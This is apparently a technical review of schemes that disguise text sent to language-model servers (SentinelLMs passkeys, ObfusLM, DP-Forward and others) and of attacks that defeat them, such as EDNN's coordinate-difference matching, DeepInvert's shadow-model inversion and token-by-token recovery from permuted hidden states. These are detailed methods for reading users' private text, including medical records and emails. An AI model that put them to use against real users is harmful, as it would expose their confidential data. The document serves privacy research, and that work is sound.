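| MNLI, accuracy (matched genres) | 9,815 | 83.91 | 84.04 | 87.6 |
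| QNLI, accuracy | 5,463 | 90.66 | 90.96 | 92.8 |
| RTE, accuracy | 277 | 65.70 | 65.34 | 78.7 |
| WNLI, accuracy | 71 | 56.34 | 56.34 | none given |

The CoLA baseline for RoBERTa looks like a mistake. Mishra and colleagues compare their keyed models with a score of 67.8, but the published score for RoBERTa-base is 63.6. *RoBERTa* (2019), the paper that introduced the model, reports 67.8 as the test score of an ensemble, which combined the predictions of several 24-layer models. RoBERTa-base has 12 layers. Against 63.6, the keyed models lost 4.6 and 3.0 points, not 8.8 and 7.2.

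Even those smaller losses are hard to interpret, because with 1,043 sentences, a Matthews correlation around 0.6 has a standard error of two to three points from the choice of sentences alone. Both keys gave scores below the baseline, so there may well be a real but modest shortfall.

On RTE, the baseline is correct and the gap is larger. The published 78.7% corresponds to 218 correct answers out of 277, and the keyed models gave 194 and 191. Sampling error is unlikely to explain a gap of 24 to 27 answers. All three percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 277, which also shows that they are validation scores. Hugging Face labels the RoBERTa figures as test results, but RoBERTa's developers label them as validation scores in their own notes.

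Different tuning might explain the difference in scores. *RoBERTa* reports tuning the 24-layer model with two batch sizes and three learning rates for each task, training for ten epochs (passes through the training data), stopping early at the best validation score, and taking the median of five runs. The base model was presumably tuned in much the same way. Stopping at the best validation score and then reporting that score raises it a little. Mishra's example command for CoNLL-2003, by contrast, sets neither a learning rate nor a number of epochs.

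RTE has only 2,490 training examples, so the length of training makes a big difference. Three epochs with a batch size of 32 give the model about 230 updates, while ten epochs give it between 780 and 1,560, depending on the batch size. If the keyed RoBERTa was trained on the shorter schedule, that could have lowered its score even if the key had no effect.

Another possible explanation is that the baseline was first fine-tuned on a related task, but a carefully tuned, unprotected RoBERTa-base can get close to 78.7% without that step. For their leaderboard entry, the RoBERTa developers began training on RTE from a model already fine-tuned on MNLI, a much larger dataset for a similar task, but their notes describe the validation scores as coming from training on a single task. A ten-epoch run of the ordinary public checkpoint in Hugging Face's software also reached 77.98%, two answers short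 of the published score.

BERT had a much easier baseline to match. Hugging Face trained it once per task, for three epochs on most tasks, using fixed settings that it did not try to optimize. It also used the cased version of BERT, which distinguishes capital letters, whereas Mishra's example model is built on the uncased version, so the BERT comparison on GLUE is between two different checkpoints. The difference in how the two baselines were produced for BERT and RoBERTa is probably the main reason the large losses appear only for RoBERTa.

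### What the comparison can and cannot separate

In the GLUE and CoNLL-2003 experiments, BERT always had three glides and RoBERTa ten. Neither model was tested with the other's number of glides, so the experiments do not directly test whether the extra glides caused RoBERTa's losses. RoBERTa lost less than BERT on CoNLL-2003 despite having more glides, which is evidence against this explanation. The algebra is stronger evidence against it, because in the released code the number of glides only changes which number the layer normalisation removes.

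Results from two keys show roughly how much scores vary between runs, but they don't provide proper error bars. The keyed models differ by three answers on RTE and by 1.5 points on CoLA. Scores from ordinary fine-tuning vary at least as much. In *Text classification examples*, three runs of BERT on MRPC with the same script and the same type of processor had accuracies of 86.5%, 83.6% and 84.6%. A difference of two or three points on a small task, in either direction, is therefore very weak evidence about a key's effect.

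The WNLI scores can't be used to judge how the passkey affects accuracy. Unprotected BERT scores 56.34% (40 out of 71), the score a model gets by always giving the more common answer, and the keyed models score at the same level. Researchers usually leave WNLI out of GLUE results. *Efficient Distributed Optimization under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2025) attributes this to the validation examples, which are slightly altered training examples with the opposite labels, so a model that memorises its training data does badly. The 24-layer RoBERTa model reached 91.3%, but only with a reformatted version of the data and a special training objective.

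Parity on QQP and MNLI is stronger evidence than parity on MRPC or RTE. QQP has over 40,000 validation examples and MNLI nearly 10,000, so even a one-point loss would stand out from sampling error. The borrowed baselines still limit how precisely parity can be measured.

Huang and colleagues supply the missing comparison for one task, SST-2, by training both the original and keyed versions themselves. They adjusted the glide reflection to match the released code. BERT rose from 92.7% to 93.5% with the key, and RoBERTa fell from 95.4% to 94.7%. On 872 sentences, that is about seven more correct answers for BERT and six fewer for RoBERTa. Each score has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.9 points, so neither change is distinguishable from zero. Nobody has published a similar paired rerun for RoBERTa on CoLA or RTE, where it would settle whether the key lowers accuracy.

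## How the passkey-protected embeddings were read

The server in *SentinelLMs* receives codes that it cannot reverse, but it also holds the table that turns each code into a vector. If the server's operator can match a protected vector to the public BERT vector it came from, they learn the word without breaking the hash. The privacy of the text therefore depends on the glide reflections applied to the vectors. Mishra and colleagues tested these in two ways, and both tests gave results close to chance. Later that year, Lin and colleagues recovered every token with a short calculation that neither test covered.

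### What the designers' tests could detect

Mishra and colleagues first tested whether protected vectors still lie close to their originals by looking up the nearest public vector to each one. This found the right token 0.009% of the time, or for about three of BERT's 30,000 tokens. Blind guessing would find about one. The test would have exposed a plain vocabulary permutation.

A nearest-neighbour search can fail even when the attacker knows how to undo the displacement. If a user added 1,000 to every coordinate of every vector, the search would fail almost completely, although anyone could subtract the 1,000. The glide reflection in the released code works similarly, since it adds a single number to all 768 coordinates of a token's vector. Adding 0.5 to each coordinate moves the vector by 0.5 × √768, or about 14, while BERT's token vectors are only a little over 1 in length. The search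 then mostly finds public tokens whose coordinates have a high average.

The second test checked whether tokens keep the same neighbours. Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned the protected model on ten examples, ranked each token's neighbours, and compared the rankings with those in the original model. The rankings agreed about 0.01% of the time. In principle this is the better test, because it could detect a rotation, which moves every vector far from its original but preserves the distances between tokens.

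How to interpret the 0.01% depends on two details. One is whether all tokens share the same random numbers. If they do, a glide is a reflection followed by a common shift, which preserves every distance between tokens exactly. Rankings by distance should then agree almost perfectly, and a result near zero would most likely come from the shuffle. Token 2,031 in the original table might be row 19,204 in the protected one, so two lists of row numbers would differ even if the neighbours were identical. The comparison can measure the geometry only after the shuffled row numbers are translated back.

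If each token has its own random numbers, as the formula in Lin and colleagues' paper suggests, the glides do scramble the rankings. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, which separates two tokens by about 9 units. A token's nearest neighbours are therefore those with similar random numbers. In that case the test result is genuine, but it still doesn't cover an attacker who removes the added number before comparing tokens.

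Fine-tuning on ten examples makes little difference, because ten short texts contain at most a few hundred different tokens. Nearly all of the 30,000 rows therefore receive no gradient and stay as the key transformation left them.

### Matching differences between coordinates

Lin and colleagues noticed that adding the same number to every coordinate leaves the differences between coordinates unchanged. Suppose the four-dimensional vector for "Oslo" is (0.2, −0.5, 0.3, 0.4), whose coordinates average 0.1. A glide with translation 0.6 adds 0.6 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 to each coordinate and gives (0.6, −0.1, 0.7, 0.8). The table compares this protected vector with two public ones. Each successive difference is a coordinate minus the next, and the last is the fourth minus the first.

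| Vector | Coordinates | Distance from protected vector | Successive differences | Distance between differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Oslo", protected | (0.6, −0.1, 0.7, 0.8) | – | (0.7, −0.8, −0.1, 0.2) | – |
| "Oslo", public | (0.2, −0.5, 0.3, 0.4) | 0.80 | (0.7, −0.8, −0.1, 0.2) | 0 |
| "clinic", public | (0.5, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3) | 0.56 | (0.4, −0.5, 0.3, −0.2) | 0.71 |

An ordinary nearest-neighbour search returns "clinic" because the glide has moved "Oslo" closer to "clinic". A search on the differences returns "Oslo", at a distance of exactly zero.

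The attack, Element-wise Differential Nearest Neighbor (EDNN), applies this to the whole vocabulary. For each protected and public vector, the attacker moves the first coordinate to the end and subtracts the shifted vector from the original. The attacker then measures the distance between each protected result and each public result, and matches each protected token to the public token whose result is closest.

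EDNN needs only the two embedding matrices, both of which the server has. It doesn't need the passkey, any training, or the user's text. It produces a dictionary from codes to words, so when the codes for "Anna Berg liked the clinic in Oslo." arrive, the server can look them up. The dictionary works for every later message under the same key. If the user switches to a new passkey, the server can rerun the search on the new table.

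Lin and colleagues protected their models with ten glides and fine-tuned them before attacking them. EDNN recovered 100% of the tokens in BERT and RoBERTa on all the GLUE tasks and on CoNLL-2003, and in multilingual BERT on XNLI, both in-language and zero-shot. Fine-tuning barely changed the differences that the attack compares, so it protected no tokens. On SST-2, a protected token's differences were about a thousand times closer to those of its own original than to those of any other token, so even much heavier fine-tuning would probably not have stopped the attack.

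Given this margin, the conversion almost certainly did not double the token vectors in the models Lin and colleagues attacked, although Mishra's example command includes an "embedding rescaling factor" of 2. Doubling the vectors would have doubled their differences too, and the distance between each token and its own original would have been about as large as those differences. EDNN might still have found the right tokens, but not by a factor of a thousand. The margin does not show whether the models behind the published benchmark scores had doubled vectors.

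Drawing every coordinate of the reflection and translation vectors at random would defeat EDNN, because it would change the differences. But this version cut accuracy to nearly 50%, which made it useless for the task. Lin and colleagues don't report how many tokens a different attack could recover from it. They also didn't test anything between this version and the one that keeps the accuracy but leaks everything, such as random vectors scaled down to the size of BERT's embeddings.

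### The no-invariant condition

Lin and colleagues turn the attack into a general requirement, which they call fixed-point nonexistence. Write a token's vector e as a column, and suppose the protection replaces it with We + b, where W is a secret matrix and b a secret vector. An attacker would like to find a matrix A that gives the same result before and after protection:

A(We + b) = Ae for every e

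This holds exactly when AW = A and Ab = 0. The matrix A = 0 always satisfies both equations, but it maps every token to zero, so the tokens can't be told apart. There must be no other solution that an attacker could find without the key. The paper's wording is no "trivial" solution, which must be an error for "nontrivial". The paper also prints the invariance condition with the wrong function on the right-hand side, although the two equations that follow are correct.

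For the glide reflection, W is I − (2/d)J, where I is the identity matrix and J is a d × d matrix of ones, and every coordinate of b is the same number. Then AW = A − (2/d)AJ, which equals A if each row of A sums to zero. Such an A also makes Ab = 0, because the coordinates of b are all equal. This works even if b differs from token to token, so the attacker doesn't need to know whether the tokens share their random numbers.

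The row (1, −1, 0, 0), for example, subtracts the second coordinate from the first. It gives 0.7 for "Oslo" in the table above, whether or not the embedding is protected. EDNN uses a matrix of rows like this one.

A vector with 768 coordinates has 767 independent combinations of this kind, and the key leaves them all unchanged. It therefore hides only one number per token, the average of the coordinates, even if the glide is repeated.

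A protection can pass the two equations and still be unsafe. Suppose a user flips the sign of every coordinate, so that W = −I and b = 0. Then AW = A becomes −A = A, which only A = 0 satisfies, so the scheme passes. But an attacker can simply flip the signs back, and the length of every vector is unchanged. The equations cover only linear invariants, and lengths and distances are nonlinear. Lin and colleagues state the general requirement for invariants of any kind, but acknowledge that they have not shown their conditions to be sufficient. They also propose a second requirement, (k, ε)-anonymity, under which noise makes each token hard to distinguish from a group of others.

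### Why the accuracy survived

The no-invariant condition also connects the leak to the benchmark scores. The protected models probably scored so well because BERT's first layer normalisation removes the number that the key adds. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) describes this step as a projection that discards the part of a vector pointing along (1, 1, …, 1).

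*Geometry and Dynamics of LayerNorm* (2024) writes the projection as multiplication by the fixed matrix P = I − (1/d)J, with J as above. The rows of P sum to zero, so PW = P and Pb = 0. P is therefore one of the invariants that Lin and colleagues' condition forbids, and BERT applies it immediately after looking up the tokens.

Let x be the sum of the original token, position and segment vectors, and let c be the number that the glides add to each coordinate. Then

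P(x + c(1, 1, …, 1)) = Px

because P turns (1, 1, …, 1) into zero. The later layers therefore receive the same numbers with or without the key.

This conclusion is inferred from Lin and colleagues' description of the code and from BERT's architecture; they do not draw it themselves. Converting a public BERT and comparing its hidden states with the original's before any training would test it. If it is right, a server removes the protection simply by running the protected model. An attacker could skip EDNN's subtraction, apply P to both embedding matrices and match the rows directly.

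The inference assumes that the arithmetic is precise enough. In 32-bit arithmetic, the rounding error from adding 0.5 to a coordinate of a few hundredths is negligible. In the 16-bit format BF16, neighbouring values between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.004 apart, which is roughly a tenth of a typical coordinate. Storing the shifted embeddings in BF16 could therefore reduce accuracy somewhat, even though the shift cancels exactly in the formula.

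With 32-bit numbers and no rescaling, tuning is the most likely cause of RoBERTa's shortfalls on CoLA and RTE. People using the public checkpoint without a key have seen similar shortfalls. In *Replicating RoBERTa-base GLUE results*, marklee followed the original developers' settings but could not match the published scores on RTE, CoLA, STS-B and MRPC. The keyed models fell well short only on RTE and CoLA, so the overlap is partial.

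### A second team's attacks on SST-2

Huang and colleagues also attacked the keyed and original models they had trained on SST-2. They did not run EDNN, so their results are a separate check on how much the glides hide. The table gives task accuracy on SST-2 and top-1 token recovery for four of their attacks, in per cent.

| Model | Task accuracy | Nearest neighbour | DEML | InvBert | DeepInvert |
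|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, original | 92.7 | 94.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| BERT, keyed | 93.5 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RoBERTa, original | 95.4 | 90.1 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| RoBERTa, keyed | 94.7 | 87.2 | 98.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 |

DEML searches for input vectors that would produce the hidden states the server observes. InvBert and DeepInvert train a model to predict tokens from hidden states. All three recovered essentially the whole text from the keyed models, just as they did from the originals, so the key gave no measurable protection on this task. It also caused no measurable loss of accuracy.

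The nearest-neighbour column is the most surprising, because Mishra and colleagues had reported 0.009% for an attack of that name. The two attacks probably compared different vectors. Mishra and colleagues searched with the protected embeddings, which still contain the added number. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues attacked hidden states from the third layer, where layer normalisation would already have removed the added number. Their search would then use practically the same vectors whether or not the model had a key, which fits the scores of 95.0% and 94.5% for BERT. The search misses some tokens even in the unprotected models, presumably because three layers of attention have mixed in information from the surrounding words.

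The trained attacks fit the same explanation. The attacker has to train them on text protected with a different key from the user's, so they might work poorly on the user's text if the two keys produced different hidden states. But if layer normalisation removes both keys, the attacker is in effect training on correctly labelled examples from the user's own model.

Huang and colleagues' results for the unprotected models also count against one remedy that Lin and colleagues suggest. In that design, the user protects the embedding matrix with homomorphic encryption, and the server computes the first several layers on encrypted values, then requests decryption of the result so that the remaining layers can run at normal speed. The server would then have ordinary hidden states, and the best attacks recovered every token from the third layer of unprotected BERT and RoBERTa. Decrypting a little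 later might not help much, because recovery against another protection, ObfusLM, was still high at the fifth layer, the deepest that Huang and colleagues tried.

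## Nine text protections compared under one attack

The passkey scheme in *SentinelLMs* kept BERT's accuracy but hid none of the text, and a different transformation might do better. In August 2026, Huang and colleagues attacked nine text protections, including that one, with one method, DeepInvert. When a protected model still handled individual words well, DeepInvert usually recovered most of those words. Two noise-based schemes may do better when the model only has to label whole sentences, but there is less evidence for this.

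### What each protection does to a word

Two of the nine protections, SentinelLMs and ObfusLM, depend on a lasting secret. Both combine a secret vocabulary permutation with a change to the embedding vectors. Datamix uses a different kind of secret, the private weights with which it blends several inputs. The user needs these weights to separate the answers afterwards.

The other six have no key. Santext and Custext replace words at random, favouring similar words, before the text leaves the user's device. With DPNR, CAPE and DP-Forward, the user runs the first layers locally, rescales the resulting hidden states and adds random noise. TextObfuscator trains the model to pull the vectors of related words towards shared centres, then also adds noise.

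These six schemes aren't keyed transformations, because nobody keeps the random numbers they use. Comparing them with keyed transformations shows what a user gains by destroying information instead of hiding it behind a key. Unlike a fixed permutation, the noise-based schemes also disguise the same word differently in every message.

### ObfusLM, a repair of the plain permutation

*ObfusLM* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tries to stop the server from matching the shuffled rows to the public ones by replacing each row of the embedding matrix with a blend of about ten similar rows. Its lead author, Yu Lin, had also led the team that broke SentinelLMs.

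The user first applies an ordinary vocabulary permutation to the public model, including its head. A clustering step then takes the tokens one at a time and computes each one's cosine similarity to all the others. It adds the most similar tokens until the cluster has k members, choosing only from the top 1%, or about 305 of BERT's 30,522 tokens.

Next, the user computes blending weights for every token. The weight of token j in the blend for token i starts out proportional to e^(εσᵢⱼ/2), where σᵢⱼ is the similarity between the two tokens. The user adds random noise to the logarithm of each weight and rescales the weights to sum to one. The server receives the blended matrix but not the vocabulary, and fine-tunes the model on shuffled token numbers.

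Suppose "Oslo" shares a cluster with "Bergen" and "Stockholm", and its similarity is 1 to itself, 0.6 to "Bergen" and 0.5 to "Stockholm". Before the noise is added, the three weights are 0.49, 0.27 and 0.23 at ε = 3, and 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 at ε = 0.1. The noise is the same size in both cases, because the formula sets it to the spread of the logarithms divided by ε, and that spread is proportional to ε. Lowering ε therefore reduces the difference in weight between "Oslo" and its neighbours without adding noise.

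The scheme aims for a property called (k, ε)-anonymity. A transformation P has this property if every embedding e belongs with a set S of at least k embeddings such that, for every e′ in S and every set O of possible outputs,

Pr[P(e) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[P(e′) ∈ O]

At ε = 0.1 the factor e^ε is about 1.1, so an observer who sees one blended vector learns very little about which of the k tokens it came from. Differential privacy would require the same protection for every pair of tokens in the vocabulary, including unrelated ones such as "Oslo" and "although". Limiting the requirement to similar tokens preserves more accuracy.

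The guarantee has gaps. Some clusters end up with fewer than k members, and in a cluster of one the "blend" is the original row, which the server can look up. Lin and colleagues say they do not aim to protect tokens without close neighbours. Their proof also bounds one blending weight at a time, while the server receives a vector that depends on up to ten of them, so the real ε is probably higher than the stated one. The largest gap is that the definition covers a single vector in isolation. A server that sees "Anna Berg liked the clinic in" before the disguised word has far more information for guessing that word.

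With k = 10 and ε = 0.1, the designers report that BERT's accuracy fell from 92.0% to 89.1% on SST-2 and from 90.7% to 87.5% on QNLI. A nearest-neighbour attack recovered 20.0% of the tokens on SST-2 and 20.8% on QNLI, the basis for their claim of a "nearly 80% resistance rate". InvBert recovered 28.1% and 24.1%. Results varied more on other GLUE tasks. The nearest-neighbour attack recovered 34.5% of the tokens on MNLI. On CoLA, the Matthews correlation (× 100) fell from 56.6 to 29.4, because judging grammar depends on the exact word, which blending removes.

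They also tried to read the text as a substitution cipher. The attacker listed a few candidates for each token and used a language model to choose the most plausible sentence. This raised ROUGE-L, a measure of overlap with the original text, only from 24.7 to 29.4. The designers thought the gain was small because the tokens in a cluster are grammatically interchangeable, so a language model can't be used to pick the right one. DeepInvert's results suggest that context reveals much more about the right token than this explanation implies.

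### How DeepInvert works

The attacker is the server, which knows what kind of protection the user applied but not the key. It builds a shadow model by applying the same protection to the public checkpoint with its own key, then runs its own text through that model. This produces a large set of disguised vectors, each labeled with its token, which the attacker can use to train an inversion model to predict the token from the vector. In the SST-2 experiments, the attacker used that task's 67,349 training sentences.

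InvBert overfits to the attacker's key when it is used against ObfusLM. Its inversion model learns where that key puts a word such as "audience", but the user's key puts the word somewhere else. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy on the user's vectors fell as training continued. But the right word was usually among the model's top 100 guesses, so some of what it learned carried over to the user's vectors.

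DeepInvert builds on those rough guesses by also training on the user's disguised vectors, for which the attacker has no answers. It makes two damaged copies of each sentence, replacing about 20% of the positions with a blank marker in one and 40% in the other. A "teacher" model predicts the tokens from the lightly damaged copy, and a "student" must reach the same predictions from the heavily damaged one. The training loss is

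L = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(studentᵢ ‖ teacherᵢ)

where n is the number of positions and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The attacker compares only the teacher's 500 most likely tokens at each position. The teacher is a slow-moving average of past versions of the student, which stops the two from chasing each other's mistakes.

Each round of training starts with the labelled shadow data and then switches to the user's data. The share of user data grows from 30% to 70% over the rounds because the teacher's predictions are poor at first.

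Against ObfusLM, the attacker uses seven shadow models, each with a different key. Each key gives "audience" a different cluster number and a slightly different blend, so the inversion model can no longer rely on the word's exact position. The word's relationships to other words stay the same under every key, including the user's unknown key. The recovery rate was above 60% with one shadow model and 73.5% with seven.

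The blanks raise recovery even more than the extra keys do. With seven shadow models but neither the blanks nor the 500-token comparison, recovery was 37.7%. Adding only the comparison raised it to 39.3%, while adding only the blanks raised it to 70.2%. To fill in blanks, a model must use the surrounding words, which (k, ε)-anonymity leaves out.

For noise-based protections, the attacker first rescales the vectors and keeps only the 384 of 768 directions in which ordinary hidden states vary most. Noise spreads evenly over all directions, so dropping half of them removes half of the noise energy and little of the signal. Against DPNR at ε = 10, the two steps together raised recovery from 60.5% to 78.5%.

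### Accuracy and recovery side by side

The table gives results for RoBERTa-base on SST-2, the news-topic task AG News, and CoNLL-2003. ObfusLM uses ε = 0.1, and the other schemes with an ε use 3. All numbers are percentages, and "read" is DeepInvert's top-1 token recovery.

| Protection | SST-2 accuracy | SST-2 read | AG News accuracy | AG News read | CoNLL F1 | CoNLL read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
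| None | 95.4 | 100.0 | 94.9 | 100.0 | 95.5 | 100.0 |
| Datamix | 90.0 | 93.8 | 94.1 | 97.9 | 0.4 | 92.9 |
| Santext | 84.6 | 84.4 | 91.5 | 80.4 | 77.3 | 76.8 |
| Custext | 93.0 | 94.3 | 94.1 | 96.5 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| TextObfuscator | 90.7 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 81.1 | 93.1 | 95.7 |
| ObfusLM | 86.4 | 73.5 | 92.9 | 78.1 | 86.2 | 56.3 |

ObfusLM leaked the least on all three tasks, but its measured leakage rose the most compared with earlier attacks. The best earlier attack recovered 26.2% of the tokens on SST-2, and InvBert recovered 17.5% on AG News and 27.7% on CoNLL-2003. A user who relied on those results would have underestimated the leak by a factor of 2 to 4.5.

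Custext scores well mainly because it evidently leaves most words unchanged at ε = 3. On BERT, just looking up the nearest public vector recovered 84.5% of its tokens, and that search can hardly succeed on a word that Custext has replaced.

The table omits SentinelLMs and the three schemes that only add noise (DPNR, CAPE and DP-Forward), which Huang and colleagues tested at ε from 1 to 15. DPNR protected less as ε rose, with recovery on SST-2 increasing from 34.9% at ε = 5 to 86.9% at ε = 15. CAPE and DP-Forward resisted the attack much better, but both had an F1 of zero on CoNLL-2003.

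In text generation, the model writes an answer and the attacker tries to read the prompt. The next table covers questions from medical licensing exams. ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words between the model's answer and a reference answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Protection | Llama3-8B, ROUGE-1 | Llama3-8B, read (%) | Qwen3.5-27B, ROUGE-1 | Qwen3.5-27B, read (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
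| None | 80.4 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 99.9 |
| Santext, ε = 3 | 53.9 | 71.1 | 51.4 | 72.5 |
| DPNR, ε = 15 | 72.5 | 95.3 | 4.3 | 33.1 |
| DP-Forward, ε = 15 | 2.3 | 8.4 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| ObfusLM, ε = 1 | 47.1 | 80.4 | 35.3 | 85.2 |

No row combines a usable answer with a private prompt. ObfusLM does badly on both, and it loses far more answer quality than its designers measured. In their test on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, Llama3-8B's ROUGE-1 fell only from 75.5 to 70.9 at the same ε. They also proposed a stronger version, ObfusLM+, which blends the coordinates of the vectors as well as the tokens. It reduced nearest-neighbour recovery to zero, but ROUGE-1 on a second set of instructions fell from 70.3 to 49.0. Huang and colleagues give no results for ObfusLM+.

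Results on company emails were similar, with DeepInvert recovering 72.3% of the tokens protected by ObfusLM on Llama3-8B and 78.8% on Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5.6 marked sensitive tokens such as names, diagnoses and measurements, and the attack mostly recovered these about as often as other tokens. The clearest exception was ObfusLM on Qwen3.5-27B with emails, where the attack recovered 70.1% of sensitive tokens, almost nine percentage points below the overall rate.

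Recovered text can also contain plausible errors. In one medical example, the attack correctly recovered that the patient was a 32-year-old woman with a history of depression treated with fluoxetine, but it changed her "major" depressive disorder to "minor" and her pulse from 132 to 110. An attacker can infer from context that a pulse belongs there, but not its value. Even with these errors, the attack exposes the patient's condition and medication.

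### Whether protection and accuracy must conflict

Huang and colleagues conclude that protection and usefulness trade off in tasks that depend on individual tokens, including text generation, and much less in sentence classification. The geometry of *DP-Forward* (Du, Yue and colleagues, 2023) shows why this is plausible. The method treats a sentence's hidden states as a single table of numbers and rescales it to a total length of 1, so two sentences can be at most 2 apart. For a table with 128 positions and 768 coordinates, the paper gives a noise variance of about 0.6 when ε is 8, so the noise in any one direction is typically about 0.8.

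A classifier that uses the whole table can often tell two very different sentences apart despite noise of that size. But if the length is spread evenly, each position has only 1/√128 of it, or about 0.09, so two different words there are at most about 0.18 apart, which is too small to detect through the noise. Labeling names and carrying out the attack both depend on telling single words apart, so the noise prevents both.

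Even so, accuracy and protection don't have to conflict. Labelling "Oslo" as a location requires only the information that it is a place name, so a scheme that replaced every place name with another could in principle keep its F1 and still hide where the clinic is. ObfusLM's clusters partly do this, and ObfusLM has the lowest recovery in the CoNLL-2003 columns with a moderate F1. Exact keyed transformations are also exceptions, because they preserve accuracy regardless of how much they leak. Low accuracy doesn't guarantee protection either. Datamix had an F1 of 0.4 on CoNLL-2003, but the attacker still recovered 92.9% of the tokens.

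The sentence-level half of the claim has weaker support. On AG News, every protection in the table kept its accuracy above 91%, yet the attack recovered at least 78% of the tokens. The favourable cases are CAPE and DP-Forward at low ε on SST-2, but other measurements of both schemes conflict with these results. Lin and colleagues found that BERT with DP-Forward at ε = 8 scored 52.5% on SST-2, which is close to guessing.

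Where the user adds the noise probably explains much of that difference. Du and colleagues report 87.4% on SST-2 at ε = 8, against 91.8% without protection, but they added the noise after BERT's last layer. By then the user has run nearly the whole model, which leaves little reason to use a server. They also tested other positions under a central guarantee, which assumes that many users' data are shuffled together. At a central ε of about 3, accuracy was 90.1% with noise after the last layer, 83.9% after the third and 61.5% with noise added directly to the input embeddings.

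The paper's inversion test used the last of these positions. At a central ε of about 8, a nearest-neighbour attack recovered 18.1% of the tokens on SST-2, down from 100% without noise. The model with noise in that position was 62.8% accurate. The paper's high accuracy and low token recovery therefore come from different versions of the scheme.

The conflict is harder to resolve for CAPE. At ε = 5, Lin and colleagues measured 81.0% accuracy on SST-2, and InvBert recovered 97.3% of the tokens. On QNLI, with the same ε, accuracy was 54.9% and recovery was 1.9%. The difference suggests that the noise was tiny relative to the hidden states on SST-2 and overwhelming on QNLI, or that something went wrong in one of the tests. Neither test showed both high accuracy and low leakage.

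### How far the recovery figures carry

DeepInvert's main results come from an attacker that trains on the same vectors it is trying to read. On SST-2, with ObfusLM and RoBERTa, recovery was 73.5%. When the attacker trained on other sentences from the same user instead, recovery on new text was at most 54.5%, and with only 50 such sentences it was 40.2%. A server that stores every vector it receives can train on them later, so the higher figure is the right estimate for old messages, while the lower ones are closer to the risk for new messages as they arrive.

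The attacker also had text of the same kind as the user's. With 60,000 Wikipedia sentences in place of film reviews, recovery from ObfusLM fell from 73.5% to 47.1%. The drop was smaller for TextObfuscator, from 91.6% to 83.8%, and for Santext, from 84.4% to 73.3%. Huang and colleagues did not test an attacker who had only unrelated text and also lacked access to the target messages. Such an attacker would probably recover less from ObfusLM than one with either limitation alone. Computing time is no obstacle to the attack, since training took 7–10 hours on one H800 GPU for ObfusLM and one to two days on four of them for the large generative models.

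The values of ε in the tables are not comparable across schemes, even when the numbers are the same. In DP-Forward, ε limits how well an observer can tell any two whole sentences apart. In ObfusLM, it applies only to members of the same cluster. DPNR limits each coordinate separately rather than the vector as a whole, and TextObfuscator doesn't limit the size of the hidden states, so its ε guarantees nothing. The effect of the same ε within one scheme can also depend on the model. At ε = 15, DPNR's noise has an average size of 0.056, compared with 0.37 for the hidden states of Llama3-8B and 0.084 for those of Qwen3.5-27B. This is why the noise left the hidden states readable and useful in Llama3-8B, but neither readable nor useful in Qwen3.5-27B.

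Different teams can also get very different results with the same attack. On BERT and SST-2, InvBert recovered 3.9% of the tokens from TextObfuscator when Lin and colleagues tested it and 99.2% when Huang and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues trained the attack for 25 epochs instead of 10. Their version of TextObfuscator was also more accurate, so it probably hid less. For ObfusLM at ε = 0.1, however, the two teams' InvBert figures agree almost exactly, at 28.1%. A faulty copy of ObfusLM is therefore unlikely to explain DeepInvert's success, although the copy lost 7.6 points of accuracy and the original only 2.9.

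A separate paper, *BeamClean* (Kale, Mylonakis and colleagues, 2025), also supports the idea that an attacker can use context to undo noise. Its method attacks noisy embeddings with no access to the model except its public embedding table. It estimates the noise and decodes the sentence together, using a language model to predict which words are likely to follow each other. It beat a plain nearest-neighbour search in every test with Gaussian or Laplace noise.

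As of early December 2026, the designers of the nine protections do not appear to have published a reply to DeepInvert. ObfusLM's lead author had moved on to covariant obfuscation five months before DeepInvert appeared. In the covariant obfuscation paper, Lin and colleagues write that several earlier methods, including DP-Forward and Santext, lose more than 30% in accuracy and still leak over half the tokens. Huang and colleagues did not test covariant obfuscation because it had no open-source implementation.

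## Keyed transformation of large generative models

A generative model's answer often repeats the input text, whereas a classifier's label usually reveals little about it. If a clinic asks for a summary of "Anna Berg liked the clinic in Oslo", the reply will probably contain both the name and the city, so hiding only the prompt protects little. The model also generates one token at a time and uses each new token as input for the next. The server therefore has to reuse the disguised output as disguised input, so the two disguises have to match.

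The simplest solution is to use one secret mapping for both input and output. Every prompt uses the same mapping, because changing it requires transforming the whole model again, which can take hours. The server therefore accumulates text encoded under a single key.

### Reading permuted hidden states

Several designs for private text generation shuffle the model's internal values. In *PermLLM*, two parties compute on secret shares, and one of them sees shuffled values at the steps that would be slow to compute on shares. STIP and *CENTAUR* also reveal shuffled hidden states. An attacker doesn't have to guess the permutation, so the papers' argument that there are too many permutations to guess doesn't show that the designs are secure.

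In *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) first show how to recover a prompt from unshuffled hidden states. In most generative models, the hidden state at each position depends only on that token and the ones before it, so the attacker can recover the prompt one token at a time. The attacker runs every vocabulary entry through the public model as a one-token prompt and keeps the entry whose hidden state matches the first one observed. If that entry is "Anna", the attacker next runs "Anna" followed by each vocabulary entry, and continues this way to the end of the prompt. For a 50-token prompt and Llama 3.1's vocabulary of about 128,000 entries, this takes at most 6.4 million short runs, compared with about 10²⁵⁵ possible prompts. Using a language model to pick likely tokens to try first reduces the search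 to about 100 candidates per position and the whole attack to about two minutes.

Rounding differs slightly between computers, so the attacker accepts any state within a small distance. The attack recovered all 1,000 test prompts in full from Gemma-2-2B and at least 99.7% of them from Llama-3.1-8B, at each of six layers between the 1st and the 26th.

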